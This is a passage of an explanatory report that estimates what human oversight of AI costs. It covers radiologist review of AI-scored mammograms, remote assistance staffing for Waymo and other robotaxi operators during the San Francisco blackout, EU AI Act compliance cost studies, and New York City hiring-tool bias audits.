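The cut-off is also reliable only for cases similar to those used to set it. MASAI used one AI system and one brand of X-ray machine, and its radiologists read all the mammograms at a single centre. A new machine, a different population or a software update could change what a score of 9 means, so a programme would need to check the cut-off again.

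The harm from a bad cut-off depends on what happens to the cases below it. In MASAI, a radiologist read every low-risk scan, so a cancer with a misleadingly low score could still be found. Lyth and colleagues also modelled a programme in which no radiologist reads scans scoring up to 7 and one radiologist reads the rest. Compared with Linköping's rule, it saves about €29,900 in screening costs per 1,000 women, but the health gain from using AI falls from 10.8 years of life in good health to 5.2. Keeping the dropped readings would therefore cost about €5,300 for each healthy year they preserve. Even if the model overstates that benefit fourfold, the cost would be about €21,000 per healthy year.

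## Robotaxis: how many vehicles one remote worker can cover

A driverless taxi needs human help only occasionally. When its software is uncertain what to do, it can send a request to an operations centre, which may be on another continent. The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles that one person on duty covers. At Waymo, the largest US operator, the ratio was about 43 in February 2026, and the workers who answered these requests probably cost less than a dollar a ride. Keeping enough of them on duty for an emergency would cost several times as much.

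### Advice, remote driving and monitoring

In remote assistance, the car sends a request for advice and a person responds. At an unusual road closure, the car might send its camera views and a proposed route, and the person approves it or suggests another. The car's software then determines whether it can follow the advice safely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes this arrangement at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. If nobody responds, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

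In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle from a distance. Tesla allows this as a last resort. A remote worker can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Employing a safety monitor, who sits in the vehicle and watches the whole trip, costs about as much as employing a driver.

Koopman (2026), a specialist in self-driving safety, rejects the industry's distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* and argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers. Koopman thinks the important question is whether the car and its assistant are safe together. That is a reasonable point about safety, but the distinction matters a great deal for cost, because a monitor is busy for the whole trip, while a Waymo agent typically spends seconds on a request and then takes one from another car.

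Answering requests also avoids some of the attention problem described earlier, because agents don't have to watch for a rare failure. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and it may never send a request if its software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

### What Waymo's agents cost per ride

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's staffing on 17 February 2026. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. That gives:

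- 3,000 / 70 = about 43 vehicles per agent
- 70 × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week
- 11,760 hours / 400,000 rides = 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride
- 11,760 hours / 4 million miles = 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile

The last two figures are slightly too high, because Waymo gives its rides and miles as minimums. They also include the time agents spend waiting for a request. The first figure includes every vehicle in the fleet, even those charging or parked. If 60% of the fleet were on the road, each agent would cover about 26 active vehicles.

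About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Suppose an hour of an agent's time costs $45 in the United States and $15 in the Philippines, including overheads. These figures are invented, and they average $30. The weekly bill is then $352,800, or 88 cents a ride. Each ride accounts for about ten miles of driving, including the empty miles between passengers, so the cost is about 9 cents a mile. A human driver who cost $30 an hour and averaged 15 mph would take 40 minutes to drive ten miles, at a cost of $20.

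The 88 cents doesn't cover most of the people who keep the service running. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey about remote assistance, Waymo said its agents are a "relatively small portion" of the staff who support the fleet. The others include mechanics, cleaners, security staff and depot workers. Waymo also has a separate team that talks to passengers, crews that retrieve stuck cars, and engineers.

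Training and breaks also raise the cost. Motional, another robotaxi company, trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its agents every six months. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, an agent on a shift of seven hours and 45 minutes works for six hours and 55 minutes. If the company pays for the whole shift, each working hour costs 12% more than the hourly wage.

### Comparing Waymo with other operators

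Cruise, a General Motors company that suspended its driverless service in 2023, had 1.5 workers per taxi, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026). This probably counts everyone on the payroll, since a company with 1.5 people on duty per taxi would save money by hiring drivers. If each person worked 40 of the week's 168 hours, one worker would be on duty for every 2.8 taxis. By the same conversion, Waymo needs about 294 employees to keep 70 agents on duty, or one employee for every ten vehicles. The Cruise figure may include field and depot workers, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much more efficient remote assistance has become.

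Tesla has disclosed where its remote workers are, in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many it employs.

China's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), issued by the Ministry of Transport, allow fully autonomous taxis to operate without a safety officer on board if the operator has at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Less capable taxis must carry a safety officer, and local authorities can set stricter rules. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), the requirement has since loosened, and operators have aimed for many more vehicles per officer. The Chinese company Pony.ai said on its *PONY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was confident of reaching 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of that year, up from 20.

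The table shows what each ratio would cost for a fleet the size of Waymo's in February, at the same invented $30 an hour.

| Vehicles per worker | Where the ratio comes from | Workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chinese guidelines of 2023 | 1,000 | $12.60 |
| 20 | Pony.ai, first half of 2025 | 150 | $1.89 |
| 30 | Pony.ai's target for the end of 2025 | 100 | $1.26 |
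| 43 | Waymo, February 2026 | 70 | $0.88 |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the number of vehicles per worker. Going from three to 30 saves $11.34 a ride, while eliminating Waymo's remaining agents would save only 88 cents. Pony.ai describes its assistants as monitoring vehicles, whereas Waymo's agents don't watch any particular car. An operator that pools its requests may not have to hire in proportion to its fleet, as one that assigns 30 vehicles to each worker does.

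### Why staff can grow more slowly than the fleet

Waymo's fleet had reached about 4,000 vehicles by October, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Ridership has also grown, with about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September, not far below the total for all Waymo's cities in February (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer count of its agents, so outsiders can't tell whether staffing has grown more slowly than the fleet.

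There are two reasons to expect that it would. The first is pooling. A small fleet needs spare agents in case several cars ask at once, but in a large fleet the random peaks and lulls partly cancel out. Call centres use a simple rule for this:

agents needed = workload + 2 × √workload

The workload is the number of agents who would be busy if requests arrived evenly. With this much spare capacity, fewer than one request in 25 has to wait in the examples below. Suppose each vehicle needs help twice an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. With these invented numbers, a 3,000-vehicle fleet would need roughly as many agents as Waymo has.

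| Fleet | Workload | Agents needed | Vehicles per agent | Share of time agents are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 65 | 46 | 77% |
| 20,000 | 333 | 370 | 54 | 90% |

Pooling helps less and less as the fleet grows. In this example, each agent can never cover more than 60 vehicles, because 60 vehicles produce an hour of work every hour. Real pools are also less flexible than the formula assumes. Waymo agents can take only the kinds of request they have trained for, and only a US team handles collisions and other emergencies.

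The second reason is that cars may request help less often. If each vehicle made one request an hour instead of two, the 20,000-vehicle fleet would need 193 agents instead of 370. Waymo's letter to Markey says that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gives no figures. It also says the software resolves most of its requests before an agent answers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That shows its software has improved at passing obstacles, but doesn't prove that total requests fell.

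Waymo would have to cut requests per vehicle by roughly 85% to run 20,000 vehicles with the 70 agents it had in February, and by more to handle busy periods. That may be possible over several years, but it is a lot to expect by the end of 2027.

The number of agents can't fall to zero. Someone has to talk to the police and arrange a tow truck after a collision, even if the cars never need help with driving, and new roads and cities bring situations that are new to the software. An operator that runs around the clock needs at least one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which costs $5,040 at the invented wage. For a fleet of 30 cars as busy as Waymo's, that post would cost $1.26 a ride, more per ride than Waymo pays for its whole team.

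### The San Francisco blackout

The call-centre formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

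Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although Waymo says some were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops rather than vehicles. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that stopped cars delayed an ambulance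 for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

Staffing for such an evening would be expensive, as a rough calculation shows. The example fleet of 3,000 cars has 65 agents, and 50 of them are busy with ordinary requests. If all 829 cars sent a request at the same moment, and each took 30 seconds to answer, the 15 free agents would need nearly 28 minutes to answer them. To answer every car within two minutes, the company would need 208 free agents, or 258 in total. Employing the extra 193 around the clock would add $2.43 to the cost of every ride, about three times what the normal team costs per ride. The real cars didn't all ask at once, but many met several dark signals.

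Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, though the software's requests for confirmation created the work that overwhelmed the agents. Stanford CIS also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who handles each car separately may therefore answer the wrong one first.

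An operator can prepare for a surge more cheaply by reducing the number of requests. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about unlit traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they ask less often. When its remote workers are too busy, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes fewer taxis available, brings in more workers or moves requests to another centre. Withdrawing taxis loses the company fares, but only on the days when it happens.

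Fewer requests to remote agents also mean less human checking. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and is now adjusting them to suit a larger fleet. Whether fewer requests are safe depends on how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake. Markey asked for the share of requests in which human input changed the car's plan, and Waymo declined to provide it.

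Remote workers can't solve every emergency. On 4 July 2026, traffic around San Francisco's fireworks left Waymo cars stuck again, some with flat batteries. KQED (2026) reports that more than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours. A remote worker can't move a car with a flat battery, so a company has to plan its field crews for peak demand as well.

### What Markey's investigation found

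On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports the results. All seven companies refused to say how often remote workers help their vehicles. They disclosed more about where the workers are, whether the workers can drive the vehicles, and how long information takes to travel between vehicle and worker (latency).

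| Company | Can remote workers drive? | Location | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No* | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
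| Zoox | No | United States | Worst case 333 |

Waymo has a tool that lets a US-based agent move a stopped car at 2 mph off a fast road, but the company says nobody has used it outside training.

Waymo also withheld its ratios of agents to vehicles as confidential, though it disclosed both totals. Its staffing puts a rough limit on the rate of requests, which it refused to give. If an average answer took 30 seconds and agents did nothing else all day, they could answer about one request every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate is presumably lower, because agents spend some time waiting.

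Markey's report criticises Waymo for employing people overseas who hold only a local driving licence. It is reasonable to worry that they may not know American road rules, though Waymo says it trains them in the rules where its cars drive. Moving all the work to the United States would raise the cost from 88 cents to $1.32 a ride at the wages assumed above. The extra 44 cents is noticeable but unlikely to decide whether a robotaxi service makes money.

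The report's warning about transmission delays is less convincing for remote assistance than for remote driving. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but states that nobody has found the equivalent limit for advice. A two-minute wait for an agent is 480 times as long as Waymo's overseas transmission delay. An outdated picture could still lead an agent to give bad advice, and the car might follow it. The report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. It is unclear whether delay played a part.

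The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. When the report came out, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate and was preparing a bill. The bill would cover remote workers' locations and qualifications, transmission delays and what companies must report. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, also argued after the blackout that remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). San Francisco's mayor has asked California for rules that cover extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones.

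A fixed ratio like China's would guarantee some capacity for emergencies. One worker for every three vehicles would have meant 276 people for the 829 cars in the blackout area, enough to answer them all within two minutes if nothing else was happening. But the operator would pay for those people every day, and would save nothing on staff by building a car that needed help less often. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for help would let companies choose between more staff, better software and fewer taxis on bad days. California already collects some of the information it would need to enforce such a limit, because operators must report stops of two minutes or more that need outside help. Waymo released its figures for the blackout voluntarily but still claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports.

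## The EU AI Act: a regulator's estimate of what human oversight costs

China's robotaxi guidelines set a limit on how many vehicles one remote worker may cover. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of a much wider range of systems, but lets companies decide how many people to employ and how much those people check. Before the law passed, the European Commission hired researchers to estimate what this oversight would cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) put it at €7,764 a year for each AI product. Most of that pays for about four hours of work a week, regardless of how many decisions the product makes.

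### What the Act requires, and from when

The oversight duties cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are standalone systems, such as software for employment, education and credit assessment, which are National Law Review's examples. Others are parts of products such as medical devices. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

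Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.

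Neither article sets a general minimum for the share of outputs that somebody must check or the time they must spend checking them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could check every loan decision its software makes or only a few, and it is unclear how few would be acceptable.

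None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Many web pages still give their original date, 2 August 2026. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

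The delay is mostly due to late technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, and following them is much cheaper than working out for itself how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed their deadline of August 2025. The Commission proposed that the duties start once standards or similar guidance were available, with a final date in case they were late, but the adopted law sets fixed dates.

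### How the standard cost model works

Officials often estimate the cost of a new rule with the standard cost model, which the Netherlands developed and most EU countries have adopted. It breaks a legal duty into tasks and prices each one:

yearly cost = (hours × hourly wage + purchases) × times per year × number of firms − what firms would have spent anyway

The European Commission estimated that firms would save €148,500 a year if they no longer had to register certain exempt AI systems in an EU database. Registering takes 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100. To find the number of firms, the Commission started with 222,750 that use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop AI, that a tenth of those make high-risk systems, and that a fifth of those could claim the exemption, which leaves 1,485 firms.

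The wage and the number of firms using AI come from statistics, while the hours and the three fractions are assumptions. The resulting estimate is probably good enough for a form that takes everyone about the same time. But human oversight can mean anything from a stop button to a second opinion on every decision, and Renda and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fit easily into the model's standard tables.

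### The hours behind €7,764

Renda and colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone priced five requirements from the Commission's earlier policy paper. Their reference product is a custom-built AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They used a German table of standard times for office tasks and a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

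| Requirement | Hours of itemised tasks | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | €0 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | €0 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
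| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the cost of developing the product, and human oversight makes up about a quarter of that total. The 27 hours consist of ten for hiring, nine for upgrading software and eight for training. The purchases are €500 of software and a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time, which costs €6,400 a year (200 hours at €32 an hour).

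The assumption that a tenth of one person's working time is enough accounts for 82% of the oversight estimate. Renda and colleagues offer this figure only as an example ("e.g.") and don't derive it from any record of how long oversight takes. They showed their estimates to companies at a workshop and in a questionnaire, and were told that €32 an hour was too low. They kept the rate because those companies came from richer parts of the EU. At €40 an hour, the oversight estimate would be €9,580.

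The wage affects the estimate less than the way the study scales it. Oversight costs rise in proportion to a system's development cost, so a €340,000 system counts as two products and needs twice the oversight. That may be reasonable for documentation, since a complicated system takes longer to describe, but it makes little sense for checking decisions. Suppose a company spends €17,000 building a CV-screening tool on top of an existing language model. The formula gives €776 a year for oversight, which buys about 24 hours of work, enough to check 146 CVs at ten minutes each. As AI makes software cheaper to build, the estimated cost of overseeing it falls, even if people use it for more decisions.

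The study also treats providers and deployers as one. In its example, a developer sells the same system to three customers for €50,000 each. The combined €150,000 counts as slightly less than one product, with a total oversight cost of €6,851. Each customer's share would be €2,284, even though under the Act all three have to find and train their own people.

### What it costs to check the decisions

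Suppose a bank's AI system makes 100,000 loan decisions a year and staff check 5% of them for ten minutes each. That is 5,000 checks, or 833 hours. At the study's wage, the checks cost €26,667, more than three times the study's estimate for oversight and nearly as much as its estimate for all five requirements. If the data scientist still has to monitor the whole system, oversight costs €34,431 in total.

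Checking 5% of a million decisions a year would cost €266,667, while the study's figure is still €7,764. The two amounts are equal at about 29,000 decisions a year. Below that, the study's figure more than covers a 5% check.

Checking 5% of decisions doesn't give much protection either. If 2% of the bank's decisions are wrong and staff pick cases at random, they can find at most about 100 of the 2,000 errors, at a cost of €267 per error found. They would find more if they used a risk score to check the doubtful cases first, as in Swedish breast screening.

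Renda and colleagues list several kinds of oversight that the Commission had in mind, which differ greatly in cost. The table applies invented staffing figures to the same 100,000 decisions.

| Kind of oversight | Staffing | Hours per year | Cost at €32 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision | Ten minutes each | 16,667 | €533,333 |
| A person watches the system and can stop it | One person in office hours | 2,000 | €64,000 |
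| A person reviews decisions that customers contest | 2% contested, ten minutes each | 333 | €10,667 |
| The designer builds limits into the system | Nobody during use | 0 | €0 after development |

An estimate of €7,764 is therefore plausible for a bank that reviews only contested decisions, but far too low for one that approves each loan by hand. Renda and colleagues partly admit this. Their main unknowns include what kind of oversight regulators will consider meaningful, how many existing systems have too little oversight, and whether some would need redesigning.

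A good defence of the study is that it estimates compliance cost, which excludes anything a firm would have spent without the law. A bank that already checks 5% of its loan decisions spends €26,667 on verification, but the Act adds nothing to that bill. A high-volume system might therefore have a very low compliance cost even if it is expensive to oversee.

The €7,764 is the cost before any deduction for existing practice. Renda and colleagues made that deduction afterwards, using an index of how much data each industry uses. They assumed that IT firms could avoid half the cost and transport firms about 6%, with other industries catching up over time. By 2025 the average discount was 36%, which reduced the cost of all five requirements to €18,629 per product. Heavy use of data may well go with good record-keeping, but it is a poor guide to whether a person already reviews the decisions, since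 an online retailer may process enormous amounts of data and review almost nothing.

The estimate also leaves out whether oversight works. The data scientist costs €6,400 however many serious faults they catch. Eight hours seems like little training to counter automation bias, given that recruiters and radiologists in the earlier studies found it hard to use AI advice well.

### From one product to €31 billion

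The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the same study to estimate a much higher cost. Its paper, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS replied that this was "grossly exaggerated".

Both sides start from the same calculation. Renda and colleagues divided forecast spending on AI in the EU by €170,000 to estimate the number of products, then multiplied that by the compliance cost per product. Their higher forecast for 2025 was €66.3 billion, or about 390,000 products. At €29,277 each, compliance would cost €11.4 billion that year. The study's figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, which matches Mueller's total.

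But that total assumes every AI system is high-risk and no firm already does anything the Act requires. The table shows how the total changes as these assumptions change, using the study's higher forecast throughout.

| Share of AI systems that are high-risk | Deduction for existing practice? | Cost of compliance, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Yes | €24.2 billion |
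| 35% | Yes | €8.5 billion |
| 15% | Yes | €3.6 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |
| 5% | Yes | €1.2 billion |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the share of AI assumed to be high-risk. Lowering that share from 100% to 10% divides the total by ten, while the deduction for existing practice reduces it by less than a quarter. Under the study's preferred assumptions, compliance in 2025 would cost about 1.1% of AI spending in the EU, instead of 17%.

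CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) is right that Mueller's headline figure includes costs for systems the law doesn't cover. The 35% in the table is the Center's own estimate of the share of the economy, by value, in high-risk sectors. CEPS objects to that estimate too, because the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for instance, software that grades students is high-risk, but software that plans the timetable presumably isn't.

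The 10% is an assumption. CEPS defends it by noting that the Commission expected between 5% and 15%, but the total would be three times as high at 15% as at 5%. Renda and colleagues write that the real proportion is unknown and will depend partly on how firms respond to the law. It also depends on the law's wording. The European Union's 2026 amendments narrow the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software meant only to assist users or improve performance. A change like that could alter the total more than any improvement in the estimate of hours.

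The €2.4 billion excludes certification. Renda and colleagues add €2.0 billion for it over the five years, for a total of €4.4 billion. They assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system, whereas the final Act lets some providers assess their own systems.

On the other hand, the totals may undercount oversight. The study multiplies a yearly cost by the number of systems developed in that year, so a system built in 2022 and still in use in 2025 seems to contribute one year of oversight instead of four.

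### The cost of a quality-management system

Mueller also said that a small or medium-sized business might pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk product. Nearly all of this is for a quality-management system, which providers of high-risk systems must have. It is the set of written procedures and internal checks a company uses to control how it develops its products.

The study estimates that setting up a quality management system and certifying a first product costs €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. These figures come from interviews with one expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching a single medical device. Six of 11 survey respondents at a workshop considered them the most realistic estimates.

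CEPS replied that the Center had probably just added the top figure to the yearly one, and that these costs are "only fully incurred" by a company with no such system. The addition is fair, since Renda and colleagues do it themselves and give a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450. CEPS's second point is correct, but a company that already has a system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and certify a product, more than half of what a newcomer pays.

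Mueller wrongly applies the €400,000 to a business that "deploys" a high-risk system, because deployers don't need a quality-management system. Mueller also calculates that €400,000 would take 40% of the annual profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. This is misleading because, for a provider of that size, it could be true only in the first year. After that, the annual cost would be €71,400, or about 7% of profits.

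Small providers pay much more per employee, because about half the set-up cost is the same whatever the size of the firm. Renda and colleagues estimate that a firm with 50 employees and no existing system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. That is about a fifth less than a firm with 100 employees would pay, but roughly 60% more per employee.

The average cost per product falls as a provider offers more products. Each additional product needs €13,000 to €37,500 of documentation and review, so a provider with ten products would pay between €31,000 and €67,000 for each, not counting maintenance. The cost of checking decisions, by contrast, keeps growing with use.

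### What later estimates add

Four years after the study, the European Commission wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, since most of it didn't yet apply. The Commission still estimated that its proposed amendments would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Firms no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
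| High-risk rules wait for standards | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| The Commission supervises more systems centrally | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration for exempt systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |

None of the savings comes from human oversight. The Commission's document notes that deployers must still assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and support.

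The largest saving has since become doubtful. The Commission wanted to replace firms' duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty on governments to encourage it. The final law softened firms' duty, but they still have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Without that saving, the total falls to between €74 million and €210 million.

The 34% comes from a survey of 44 companies that had volunteered to prepare for the Act early. The Commission asked how much more they would spend if there were no standards. A fifth expected an increase of over 80%, and others chose ranges such as 20–50%. Averaging the midpoints of these ranges gives 34% only if the two-fifths of companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57%, and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

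The small saving on documents is a quarter of the roughly €8,000 that the Commission's 2021 assessment gave for documentation and information, not a new measurement. The study's figures for those two requirements add up to €8,017, so the Commission seems to be reusing the same assumed minutes. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the projected savings for the wider package of digital reforms an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation".

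In the Commission's panel of small and medium-sized businesses, 30% reported uncertainty about which rules applied to them, and 12% mentioned limited resources. The survey of 44 companies asked about money already spent, but on AI literacy rather than human oversight. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% at €10,000 to €50,000. Nobody appears to have published what any company actually spends on human oversight because of the Act.

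The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, suggests that such estimates can differ widely from what firms later report. Renda and colleagues cite a 2013 forecast that the average small or medium-sized firm would pay €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2018 survey in Dublin, nine in ten such firms reported spending about €5,000 to prepare. But in a 2020 report by Datagrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of respondents said they had spent more than $100,000. Some of this gap must come from differences in who answered and what they counted.

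A better estimate of what the AI Act's oversight duties cost would require measuring the same firms before and after the duties begin. A bank could record how many AI decisions its staff check, how long each check takes and how often they overturn the result. If it starts recording only in December 2027, when the duties begin, it will know what oversight costs but not how much the law added.

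## Paying outside auditors: hiring tools, automated decisions and AI laboratories

Nobody appears to know how much firms spend on human oversight because of the AI Act, but outside auditors charge a fee, so the price of an audit should be easier to find. Audits of hiring software in New York City start below $2,000. Six outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic's offices, but no price for their work appears to be public. Both kinds of audit examine a whole system rather than individual outputs, so the cost depends much more on what the auditor has to find out than on how many decisions the system makes.

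### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement about whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias, and must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

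The auditor calculates two numbers for each group of candidates. The selection rate is the share of the group that the tool puts forward. The impact ratio, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it, is that rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Here is an invented example with 2,300 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Put forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
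|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 800 | 232 | 29% | 0.97 |
| Black men | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.73 |

US employment lawyers often use four-fifths as a rule of thumb, so a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring process may be discriminatory. In this example, the ratio is 0.93 for all women compared with all men and 0.87 for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants. Ratios below 0.8 appear only when auditors group applicants by both sex and race, which is why the law requires them to report those ratios too. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and in the audits that employers had published by late 2023, this removed a fifth of the ratios.

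The calculation is cheap because it uses totals from the employer's records, so it takes about the same work for 2,300 applicants as for 230,000. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how the auditing firm Eticas automated it. The paper lists data requirements and data reliability among the remaining difficulties, so much of the work may be obtaining usable records.

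Checking the decisions themselves would cost far more. A recruiter who spent ten minutes on each of the 2,300 applications would need 383 hours, which would cost about $15,400 at the $40.25 an hour that Dell'Acqua paid. Reviewing 230,000 applications would cost $1.54 million.

The two kinds of check measure different things, though. A tool that picked candidates at random from a large pool would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless for hiring. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so under that law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool.

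### What the audits cost

The public evidence on prices comes from companies that sell bias audits. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, a page by Langley for the auditor Bias Audit USA, lists $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Langley says that independent auditors usually start at $1,500 to $2,000, and that large firms charge in the low to middle five figures for complex work. Another seller, SOMA, advertises an audit for $9,000, including help with publishing it, and promises to finish in 21 days.

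These are advertised prices, and employers may pay more or less. Langley also writes that most firms publish no price, so the two sellers may be unusual. A low-priced auditor also has a reason to present its large competitors as expensive. Still, at these prices an employer can buy a basic audit for roughly the cost of a week of a recruiter's time. A $1,950 audit costs 85 cents per applicant for the 2,300 applicants in the example, and would cost less than a cent each for 230,000.

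### Few employers publish one

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. Some employers may also have sent their notices by email, where the students couldn't see them. But a wider search a year later had similar results. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit that was public as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

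A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, came closer to measuring violations in December 2025. His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its compliance reviews.

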